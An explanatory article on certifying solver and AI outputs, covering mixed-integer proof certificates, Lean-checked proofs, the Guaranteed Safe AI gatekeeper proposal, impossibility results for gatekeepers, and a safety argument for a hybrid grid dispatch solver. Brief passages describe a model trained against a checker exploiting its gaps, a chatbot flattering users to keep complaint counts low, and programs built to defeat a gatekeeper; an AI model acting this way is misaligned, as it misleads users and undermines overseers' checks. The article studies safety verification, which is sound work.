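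Unit commitment is much further from this standard. Solvers use tolerances to allow for floating-point rounding errors. *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, part of the manual for Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, explains that Gurobi treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is smaller than a tolerance, by default one millionth. In a model that measures power in megawatts, that is one watt, which no operator would notice.

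Rounding is more dangerous when it affects which groups of schedules the solver discards. In the three-generator unit-commitment example, suppose that only one of A and B may run and that demand is 170 megawatts, exactly what either can supply together with C. The schedule with A costs $2,450, and the one with B costs $2,662. If rounding made A and C appear to fall just short of demand, the solver would discard the cheaper schedule, return the other, and report a gap of zero. A tiny arithmetic error would then raise the cost by 8.7 percent. No solver would make this mistake with three generators, but solvers make a great many such decisions in a large problem.

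Gurobi's manual says the company cannot provide a mathematical proof that the solution to a mixed-integer problem is optimal. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) says that virtually all available mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic and cannot produce independently verifiable certificates. *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (Szeider, 2026) still describes Gurobi and its competitor CPLEX as giving no guarantee of correctness.

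A suspected solver error is hard to confirm or rule out without a certificate. In *Question regarding invalid gap 0.0000% optimality certificate on a MILP*, a post on Gurobi's support forum, a university user describes a planning model with 2.6 million constraints for a small power grid and believes that Gurobi wrongly reported an optimality gap of zero. Nobody has confirmed this, and the model could also be the cause.

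### Certificates for mixed-integer problems

A suitable proof format has existed for about ten years. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, introduced VIPR, in which a proof is a list of statements that a checker can verify one by one. Szeider works through a tiny problem that could describe two power stations. The first supplies 300 megawatts for $2,000 an hour and the second 200 megawatts for $3,000. Each runs at full output or stays off, and together they must supply at least 400 megawatts. In units of 100 megawatts and $1,000, the problem is

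$$\min\;2x_1+3x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 3x_1+2x_2\ge 4,\qquad x_1,x_2\in\{0,1\}.$$

Both stations have to run, at a cost of 5. To prove that no schedule costs less, the certificate splits the problem into two cases:

- **The second station is off**, so $x_2\le 0$. Adding this to $\tfrac32$ times $x_1\le 1$ and subtracting half the demand constraint gives $0\le-\tfrac12$, a contradiction. This case has no valid schedule.
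- **The second station is on**, so $x_2\ge 1$. Adding $\tfrac53$ times this to $\tfrac23$ times the demand constraint gives $2x_1+3x_2\ge\tfrac{13}{3}$. The cost is a whole number, so it must be at least 5.

The station is either off or on, so the cost is at least 5 in every valid schedule. VIPR needs only the four kinds of step that appear here: adding multiples of constraints, rounding, assuming a case, and combining two cases. The checker repeats the arithmetic in exact fractions. The multipliers play the same role as the prices in economic dispatch, but a large problem needs a separate set for each group of schedules the solver discards.

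SCIP, an open-source solver, can write such certificates. Version 10, released in November 2025, was the first to offer users an exact mode for mixed-integer linear problems. This mode uses fast floating-point arithmetic where it can, rounding every result in the safe direction, and switches to exact fractions when necessary. A user can check the certificate with a standard program or with one formally verified in the proof assistant HOL4. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and Wu, 2023) presents another method, which turns the certificate into a formula for an SMT solver. According to Szeider, this work uncovered ambiguities in the VIPR specification.

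SCIP's exact mode is much slower than its normal mode. On a standard collection of problems with a two-hour limit, it solved 161 test runs to optimality, while the normal mode solved 342. Hojny and colleagues put the current slowdown at around ten times. Part of this comes from features that the exact mode still lacks. It was three to four times slower than a version of SCIP limited to the same features. Writing and checking the certificate also add time, but no more than the solving itself takes.

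The certificates also have gaps. SCIP simplifies the problem before the search begins, and the VIPR certificate doesn't cover this step, although a separate method can certify it for some problems. According to SCIP's documentation, the certificate file is incomplete with default settings, and the user has to run a script to complete it before checking.

Szeider's own approach gets certificates from a commercial solver without trusting it. A program called Vorc uses Gurobi to find an optimal schedule and then, repeatedly, to compute multipliers. It converts the multipliers to nearby fractions, corrects any mismatch and tests each step exactly. Gurobi is the proposer here, although nothing in it is learned. A poor multiplier can weaken the bound or make a step fail, but it cannot make the proof wrong. Within an hour per problem, Vorc certified 21 of 223 standard test problems and SCIP's exact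 mode certified 33. Both certified only seven of the same problems, so together they covered 47. On a set of generated problems, Vorc's certificates were on average 14 times smaller than SCIP's.

A large grid operator could not yet rely on either method for its daily schedule. If exact solving took ten times as long as the 20 minutes that Xavier and colleagues cite for one large case at the operator MISO, a single run would take most of the three or four hours available. The slowdown may be larger, because commercial solvers are usually faster than SCIP. The test problems also come from many fields, so the results are only a rough guide to unit commitment.

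SCIP's exact mode has to close the gap completely, while an operator needs proof only that the schedule is within its tolerance of the optimum, often 0.1 percent. The operator could also publish the commercial solver's schedule on time and build certificates afterwards for a sample of days. That wouldn't prevent a bad schedule, but it would show how often the reported bounds are wrong. SCIP's exact mode doesn't help with AC optimal power flow because it handles only linear constraints.

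### Mathematics written by AI and checked in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant with a large library of formal mathematics. A learned model can propose any proof, but Lean's kernel accepts it only if every step follows. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model can propose another. There is usually no fallback, so a problem without an accepted proof remains unsolved.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, an early success of this design from Google DeepMind. A language model first translated a large collection of problems into millions of formal statements in Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, using a neural network to suggest promising steps, and trained the network on the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, it generated many variants of each and trained on those before returning to the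 original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the competition. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 points was equivalent to a silver medal. The computation took days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. Mistranslations did little harm in the training data, where Lean could still check a proof of the translated statement, but a mistranslated competition problem would have made the solution worthless.

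Once people have fixed the formal statement, the proposer has very little influence. Its proof may be short and clear or long and obscure, but the theorem is the same. A proposer has more influence over a grid schedule, because two schedules that pass the same check can result in very different payments to generators.

AI systems have since moved from competition problems to research. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many but not all come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A mathematician has to read the whole argument for those results. At a week per manuscript, one referee would need almost 14 years to read all 722. With a Lean proof, the referee can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions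 match the theorem in the text.

### A valid proof of a different statement

Philipp found a clear example of such a mismatch in Sundance, a new SMT solver for program verification. The input file declares a whole number $x$ and opens a temporary section with the assumption $x=1$. It then closes the section, which withdraws that assumption, and adds the assumption $x=2$. The correct answer is "satisfiable", because only $x=2$ still applies. Sundance ignored the section markers, kept both assumptions and answered "unsatisfiable". It also supplied a proof that $x$ cannot be both 1 and 2, and Philipp's verified SAT checker accepted the proof.

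The error came from how Sundance read the file. The checker made no mistake, since the proof was valid for the formula the checker received. To catch such an error, a checker has to read the original file itself and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions that are still in force, as Philipp's SMT checkers do.

VIPR certificates have the same limitation. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out that a VIPR check covers only the integer program written in the certificate file. The check therefore wouldn't reveal a line limit that a language model had left out of that program.

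A theorem stated in Lean can differ from the intended one because Lean defines a familiar symbol differently. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $3-5$ equals 0, and the equation $x-5=0$ is true for every $x$ from 0 to 5. Someone who writes this equation to mean $x=5$ has changed the theorem, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of the changed version.

Training a model to pass a checker can reward it for exploiting the checker's gaps instead of doing the task correctly. One remedy is to require acceptance from several independently written checkers, so that a bug in one isn't enough to get a wrong answer accepted. Another is to have people review the specification before training and to keep the model from changing it. Philipp proposes using certified answers as a training reward, but considers the specifications and the tools that protect them weaker than the checkers.

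## Guaranteed Safe AI: extending the design beyond optimization

Grid solvers, aircraft monitors and proof checkers each cover one kind of task. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar design for AI systems in general, including future ones more capable than people. The 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without the test driver stepping in, but that record applies only to similar conditions, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars. Even in identical conditions, a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of driving a million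 miles without failing. They therefore want a guarantee that covers every situation a mathematical model allows, including untested ones.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. In grid optimization, the specification normally includes the model of the grid. Separating the specification from the world model makes it easier to see whether a failure came from a bad rule or a bad prediction.

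The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it can be a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation rather than a proof of perfect safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that cause failures, is at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

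A dispatch run already has all three parts. The world model consists of the demand figures, the stations' limits and costs, and the matrix that predicts line flows. The specification requires the schedule to meet demand, stay within the limits, and cost at most 2 percent more than necessary. The verifier checks the schedule against the constraints and calculates a cost bound from the prices. Apart from rounding errors, its result is a proof relative to the model, which corresponds to level 9.

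The world model is the weakest of the three components. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to be conservative. The linear approximation in economic dispatch omits voltages and can underestimate the flow on a line. An operator who wants a guarantee about the physical grid has to add a safety margin for such errors or check the schedule against the full equations.

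### A task whose harms are hard to formalize

One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. The world model would describe the human body and the environment, and the specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment. No verifier can check the treatment requirement until someone turns "effective" into a formula. A program can easily enforce maximum doses and a list of dangerous drug combinations, but a prescription can satisfy these rules and still harm the patient.

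Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, suggests how a general definition of harm might look. In simplified notation, the example requires

$$P\big(\text{someone is harmed with the AI, but not if it does nothing}\big)<10^{-4}.$$

The comparison with doing nothing keeps the AI from being blamed for harm it didn't cause. But suppose a drug prevents strokes but sometimes causes serious bleeding. Of 1,000 untreated patients, 50 would have a stroke. With the drug, 20 have a stroke and 10 others, who would have stayed well without it, have a serious bleed. If the rule applies to each patient separately, the probability of harm is 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. The rule would therefore forbid the drug, even though the drug reduces the number of seriously ill patients from 50 to 30.

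The same rule is too lenient on a power grid, where doing nothing means leaving the generators as they are while demand changes, which soon causes a blackout. A controller that does nothing still satisfies the rule, because the blackout would have happened anyway. The specification therefore also needs a standard for how well the controller does its job. Dalrymple's plan includes such standards, along with a process for the people affected to decide which risks are acceptable, since questions like how many prevented strokes justify one serious bleed can't be settled by mathematics.

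### The British Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched the programme in April 2024 (The Next Web, 2024). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives a budget of £59 million over four years. It also explains that power grids were an attractive application because balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money.

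The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted safeguard that keeps another AI system within agreed limits. In Dalrymple's plan, AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change. A training process then adjusts the controller while another AI model searches for a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit under every condition in a specified set. The operator deploys the controller only after a formally verified checker accepts the proof.

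Such a proof covers the controller's future behaviour, whereas the check in a dispatch run covers one schedule. Proving a controller safe in advance is much harder, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues found when they tried to bound a dispatch network's worst excess cost. Dalrymple also allows for the black-box Simplex design that Mehmood and colleagues tested on simulated aircraft. This design checks each action just before the action takes effect, which looks more practical for a large grid.

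Dalrymple listed real-time power dispatch among possible first applications. It fits his criteria well because the physics is well understood, test problems exist in many sizes, and conventional solvers provide a standard for comparison.

### SAGEflex

SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford, was one of the programme's first application projects. It addressed a newer problem than scheduling power stations: scheduling the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid over the next decade. Small shifts in when these devices use power could replace several large power plants, but a central solver can't schedule so many of them. The alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learned controllers coordinate. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, grid operators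 haven't adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* gives the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026. The team planned to create test problems of increasing difficulty, build software for training and comparing controllers, and prepare that software for the gatekeeper workflow.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project page of the university's power systems laboratory, lists two results from 2026. The first is GradMAP, a learning method that coordinates large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The second is a demonstration of how AI data centres could help stabilize the grid's frequency by using a learned controller to adjust their processors' power limits. Neither description mentions a proof certificate or a proven limit on the probability of harm, so both results seem to advance the proposer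 more than the checker.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA cancelled two separate second phases. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025) covers the one for machine learning. ARIA had planned to give one organization an £18 million grant to develop the AI models for the gatekeeper workflow, but it stopped the selection. Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to create would soon exist anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably not have found a suitable team.

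In 2026, ARIA cancelled its planned second call for "cyber-physical applications", which would have included power grids, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Existing first-phase projects could run to their scheduled end. The original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case an interface that released only AI systems with safety guarantees could have greatly reduced the danger. ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need.

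Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In a second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, from May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. She still lists energy dispatch among possible later applications. In December 2026, ARIA's funding page invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the software.

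ARIA cited the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity as its reasons for the cancellation. It didn't report a failed grid trial, so the decision is weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work on a power grid.

### Incomplete world models

Critics can object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for a useful guarantee. People are especially hard to predict, and a guarantee can fail because of an effect that nobody thought to include in the model.

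Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which one will occur, and the verifier must confirm safety for all of them. Similarly, a dispatch model could allow demand to be anywhere between 850 and 950 megawatts. Wider ranges are safer but rule out more actions, much as designing for weak brakes makes a vehicle drive more slowly on every trip.

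They also give a formula for model errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

A grid that dispatches every five minutes has 288 steps a day. With an error probability of 0.1 percent per step, the formula guarantees only a 75 percent chance of a safe day. Raising that to 99.9 percent requires an error probability of about 1 in 288,000 per step. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence from operating records alone, the operator would need about eight years without a model error, on a grid that did not change. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the kind of test evidence that Dalrymple and colleagues find insufficient.

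They also reply that an AI system that could carry out complicated harmful plans would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a safety model has to cover every route. Their strongest reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can inspect them.

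### Harms that resist specification

Suppose developers want to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on the user's health, finances and family, so the world model would need enormous detail. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

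Developers can use a simpler measure in place of harm, but it may stop working once an AI system optimizes for it. If they measure harm by the number of complaints, for example, a chatbot can score well by flattering users who are about to make a serious mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that the specification for a powerful system may have to be very accurate.

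Their replies mostly narrow the task. A specification can be stricter than necessary, as long as everything it allows is safe. It can also apply to the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers can define a collision, even though nobody can write a formula for recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image. Some useful specifications are simple, such as the requirement that a DNA synthesizer provably can't produce certain pathogens. These replies work well for machines with a limited job but help little with a general adviser, because a rule strict enough to guarantee safety may let it say almost nothing.

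Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too, and that better AI could help find gaps in a specification. However, a proof based on a poor specification could do more damage than an ordinary training mistake if it led operators to remove other safeguards.

### The cost of verification

Even simple properties of ordinary software can take specialists a long time to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of this work. They suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, so that it learns little about the outside world. Nobody would have to trust this system or read its proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines of code could check them.

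Philipp's verified checkers show that part of this plan already works, since AI agents wrote the proofs and people mainly had to trust the much shorter specifications. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce elsewhere, people will likewise mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they will still need to examine carefully.

Controllers for physical systems are harder to verify than ordinary software. Ammann concedes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. She suggests looking for a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number, much like its energy. If the number always falls until the system settles, the system is stable. A neural network can learn a candidate function, but a separate checker must then confirm that its value falls from every relevant state. Checking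 the function takes much less computation than finding it, but could still take a lot on a large grid.

### What the impossibility results show

Two papers from November 2026 address a more basic limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper may admit a program only with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can admit every safe program without also admitting an unsafe one.

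One of his examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture and remains unproven. Running the program for a million steps without finding one doesn't prove that it is safe. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program would have to answer every question of this kind, including whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

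A second argument uses a program built to defeat a particular gatekeeper. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper certify it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the gatekeeper is sound, no such evidence exists, so the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe, but the gatekeeper can never certify it.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation until the limit. Pérez-Acle shows that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. Ordinary programs are much easier to check than ones written to defeat the checker. Among 2.2 million random programs, a 128-step test caught every one known to be unsafe.

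Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for language models that can run programs as tools. Their basic example is an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program ever finishes. If memory and running time have fixed limits, the question can be answered, but nobody knows a fast general method for problems of this kind. The paper's title is broader than its proof, which rules out only a method that works for every agent. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe.

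### Sound checks that remain possible

Neither paper rules out a sound checker that rejects some safe proposals. Pérez-Acle describes exactly what such a checker has to achieve. Let $P$ be the set of safe programs, $O$ the safe programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and $A$ the programs it actually admits. It does its job if

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

The impossibility result applies when $O$ includes every safe program. If the gatekeeper may refuse some safe programs, it can accept only programs in a form that is easy to check. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the operating system. The kernel loads only the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

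A dispatch system can reject any prediction because its fallback solver can handle every rejected case. A gatekeeper for a general assistant often has no such fallback, so a rejection can leave the task undone.

A fixed dispatch model also avoids the impossibility result for a simpler reason. The proposer submits a list of numbers, which can't contain an endless search or a hidden condition. The checker does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. Using exact fractions, it can always decide correctly whether a schedule meets the model's constraints, so this part of the check is sound and complete. The cost test can still reject a good schedule if the predicted prices are poor, but solving the linear program exactly would settle those cases.

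Franco and Gershenson also warn that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, which matters for projects like SAGEflex. Suppose 100 car chargers share a transformer rated at 500 kilowatts, and each charger can safely draw 7 kilowatts. If all of them draw full power at once, the load is 700 kilowatts, although every charger passes its own test. A central checker could prevent this by adding up the loads. Without one, the operator could limit each charger to 5 kilowatts, which is always safe for the transformer but slows charging even when most chargers are idle.

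## What a safety argument for a hybrid grid solver can claim

A dispatch checker can decide exactly whether a schedule meets the constraints of its model. To run a real grid with such a checker, an operator has to show more than that to a regulator and to its own control-room staff. Engineers make this case in a *safety argument* (or assurance case), which lists claims about a system and the evidence for each one.

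Suppose a grid operator uses the hybrid solver of Klamkin and colleagues to dispatch its grid every five minutes. A separately written checker recomputes the constraints and the cost bound for every schedule, whether it comes from the neural network or the fallback solver. Each schedule must be ready within 60 seconds of the latest data and cost at most 1 percent more than the minimum.

| Claim | Main evidence | Does it depend on the network's accuracy? |
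|---|---|---|
| Every issued schedule meets the constraints in the model | Proof of the acceptance rule; review and testing of the checker's code | No |
| Every issued schedule costs at most 1% more than the model's minimum | Cost bound recomputed in each run | No |
| Every schedule is ready within 60 seconds | Running times of the fallback alone, in stressed conditions | No, if the fallback meets the deadline alone |
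| The real grid stays within its limits | Full power flow calculations; measured flows compared with predicted ones | Partly, because the network chooses among acceptable schedules |
| No market participant gains or loses systematically | Each participant's results compared with those under a reference solver | Yes |

A bug in the checker can break the first two claims, so the operator should concentrate its reviews on the checker. Testers can also give it schedules with planted errors, such as a total one megawatt short of demand, and confirm that it rejects them. The solver's answers also need to go through the checker, because established solvers have bugs too. If the model allows overloads at a penalty, the first claim also needs a separate limit on overloads.

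### How much testing a checker replaces

Without a checker, the operator would have to show by testing that the network almost never proposes a bad schedule. Suppose the failure rate has to be below one in a million runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent, which requires

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}.$$

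Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Five-minute dispatch produces 105,120 runs a year, so the test would take 28.5 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million runs, or 45 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because consecutive runs are not independent. Demand barely changes in five minutes and the lines stay the same, so twelve runs in an hour may provide little more information than one. If only one run an hour counts, the test takes 342 years. Retraining also restarts the count. An operator who trains a new network every day collects only 288 runs on each, and 288 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

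Simulation is much faster. On the largest grid in the dispatch experiments, the networks produced 240,000 predictions in 0.64 seconds, so three million would take about eight seconds. But the result would apply only to conditions like the simulated ones. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), states that a statistical bound on a model's errors relies on the test data being similar enough to the data in actual use. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted this international technical report without changes.

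TR 5469 also suggests including more of the rare events that would do the most harm in the tests. Suppose storms account for 0.1 percent of all runs. If the network handles 3,000 simulated storms without a failure, its failure rate in storms is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so storms add less than one in a million to the overall failure rate. This makes the number of tests manageable, but the simulated storms still have to resemble real ones, and running more simulations cannot confirm that.

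A sound checker makes test evidence unnecessary for the constraints in the grid model. It rejects infeasible schedules in any weather, and retraining the neural network does not affect it. The operator still needs test evidence for everything outside the grid model, including voltages, forecast errors and wrong line ratings.

### Meeting the deadline after a rejection

If the system runs every five minutes and the checker rejects 1 percent of proposals, the solver has to step in about 1,051 times a year. If the rejections are evenly spread, that is nearly three a day. But those runs cover 88 hours in total, so the whole year's rejections could fall within a single four-day ice storm.

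Rejections are likely to cluster because unusual conditions last. When a major line fails, the grid no longer matches those the neural network was trained on, and its proposals may be rejected in every run until a crew repairs the line. Extreme weather causes the same problem because training data contain few examples of it. TR 5469 warns that a learned model may overemphasize common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of the Texas grid, describes a forecasting tool that averages seven learned models. ERCOT uses an eighth model, of a different type, for additional forecasts in some extreme weather.

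The solver may also be slowest at these times, because it has to add more line limits when the grid is congested. Suppose that proposing and checking take 0.1 seconds and that the solver takes 10 seconds on an ordinary day but 70 seconds in a storm. If all the rejections occur in storms, all 1,051 fallback schedules miss the 60-second deadline. The average run still takes only 0.8 seconds, because the network handles the easy runs quickly.

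The timeliness claim requires the solver to meet the deadline on its own, even in the worst conditions the operator wants to cover. In a sequential design, the time spent on the failed proposal also counts toward the deadline. Starting the solver and the network together avoids this delay. The solver then runs every time, so the operator saves no computing time, but for ordinary dispatch the possible saving was small anyway.

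Because of this requirement, an operator cannot use the network to take on a dispatch problem too large for the solver and still promise a schedule on time. The network can still provide an earlier answer or leave time to study more scenarios. To take on a larger problem, the operator needs a simpler fallback, such as a coarser model with wider safety margins. TR 5469 explicitly allows a safe but suboptimal backup built without AI. With such a backup, the operator would get its most expensive schedules in the hours when the network fails.

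TR 5469 also mentions switching the power off as a possible backup action. That works for a factory robot, but on a grid it would cause the harm the system is meant to prevent. If the solver is late, the operator can keep the previous schedule for a while and let reserves cover the difference. Suppose the grid is scheduled every five minutes, demand is rising by 10 megawatts a minute, and there are 200 megawatts of reserve. One missed schedule leaves a shortfall of 50 megawatts, and four in a row use up the reserve. Fifty late schedules could therefore pass without trouble if they were scattered over a year, but could force the operator to disconnect customers if they all came in one morning.

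Regular runs also show whether the solver still works. A solver that runs only after a rejection may sit idle for months, until an expired licence or a changed data format stops it on the day the operator needs it. Running it in parallel tests it every five minutes. In a sequential design, the operator could also send it a random 1 percent of accepted cases, which adds about 1,000 test runs a year.

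Most of those drills would take place in ordinary hours, so they would provide little evidence of speed under stress. The operator can test that by replaying recorded storms and simulated outages. If 3,000 stressed cases are all solved on time, the formula above implies that fewer than 0.1 percent will be late, or about one of the 1,051 fallbacks a year. If the operator had instead measured 0.1 percent on ordinary days and the true rate in storms was 5 percent, about 53 schedules a year would be late, most of them within the same few days.

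### Data the checker takes as given

The checker compares a schedule with a demand forecast, but it does not measure demand. If the forecast is 900 megawatts and customers use 930, a schedule for 900 passes every test and leaves the grid 30 megawatts short. Errors in telemetry (the live readings from power stations and lines) or in the database of line ratings and connections can go undetected in the same way.

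Some of these inputs may come from learned models. ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the batteries on its grid hold and how much power large flexible customers will use, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly steps for up to a week. It describes these tools as a way for staff to analyse market issues. If an operator fed such a forecast into dispatch, the check would not catch the forecast's errors. A battery scheduled to deliver 100 megawatts for five minutes needs 8.3 megawatt-hours. If it is forecast to hold 10 megawatt-hours but holds only 4, it runs out after less than two and a half minutes.

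Bad inputs are already a problem for conventional dispatch. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data to its dispatch program, which uses ordinary optimization. Its rule-based method for finding them is slow and error-prone, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Five-minute dispatch produces over 52,000 schedules in six months, and even a perfect checker could approve all of them if its data contained the same wrong number throughout.

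A fallback does not help when the input data is faulty, because the solver reads the same data as the network. The operator needs separate tests on the inputs and a response for when one fails. It can compare a learned forecast with a simple one based on the last few readings, or check whether measured generation matches measured consumption plus losses. If either check fails, it can hold more reserve until someone finds the cause. TR 5469 recommends diversity for redundant components, such as different training data and development teams, since two forecasts built from the same faulty records may agree even though both are wrong.

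Zheng and colleagues propose writing each learned component's assumptions into an explicit contract, including those about sensor quality, delays and the conditions in which the component should work. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of a normal-looking number. In dispatch, a battery forecast could report "unknown" when its latest reading is ten minutes old, and the scheduler could then leave that battery out. The safety argument should list these assumptions next to the feasibility claim, because the claim holds only while the assumptions hold.

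### Physical limits and fair treatment

Even with correct data, the linear model can underestimate the flow on a line. Suppose the real flow can exceed the predicted flow by up to 3 percent. On a line rated at 1,000 megawatts, a predicted flow of 980 passes the check, but the real flow could reach 1,009. Lowering the checker's limit to 970 solves this but leaves 30 megawatts of capacity unused in every run. The 3 percent figure comes from measurements, so this part of the argument is statistical, and rare errors again take a long time to rule out.

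An operator that has dispatched the same grid with the same linear model for years already has records of how far predicted and measured flows differ. Unlike a test of the neural network, these records remain useful after retraining, but they describe only schedules that the old solver chose. Within a 1 percent cost tolerance, a neural network could shift thousands of megawatts on a large grid, perhaps onto lines where the linear model is less accurate. A full alternating-current power flow calculation on each accepted schedule would reveal such cases before the schedule takes effect.

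Operators can collect this evidence without risk in a trial where the network proposes schedules but they still run the grid with the old solver. The trial also measures rejection rates and running times under real conditions. It can't show how generators and customers would respond to the network's schedules, because they never receive them.

Fair treatment needs its own claim because TR 5469, which is based on functional safety engineering, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A schedule that repeatedly favours one company can be safe by this definition, and the market effects described for unit commitment would not show up in a safety review.

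A steady bias is far easier to detect than a rare failure because it recurs in every run. Suppose the network gives a station one megawatt more than the reference solver on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 20 megawatts across runs. After 3,600 independent runs, the standard error of the average is a third of a megawatt, which is small enough to detect the bias. Collecting enough data takes twelve and a half days of dispatch, or some months if neighbouring runs are strongly correlated. The operator has to repeat the measurement after retraining because a new network may have a different bias.

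### How operators may rely on the check

A control room might show each accepted schedule with a message such as "verified, within 0.6 percent of optimum". The message is true of the model, but a tired operator could easily read it as a statement about the grid. The message would look the same if a substation sensor had frozen. A better display would also show the age of the oldest reading and warn when an input fails its own test.

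Human review is a weak second check at this pace. An operator on an eight-hour shift receives 96 schedules, nearly all of them fine, and has no practical way to recompute any of them. TR 5469 notes that highly automated systems can behave in unexpected ways that people find difficult to detect and control. Similarly, some pricing errors in Texas could remain hidden for months, although those errors concerned market data and not schedules from a learned model. A safety argument should therefore not rely on human review without evidence that people catch the relevant errors.

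The operator can get that evidence in a training simulator by planting a wrong line rating and recording whether staff notice it, with and without the "verified" message. This also takes many trials, because even if staff catch the error in all of 60 drills, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent. The same simulator can test whether staff can still dispatch by hand after months of rarely needing to.

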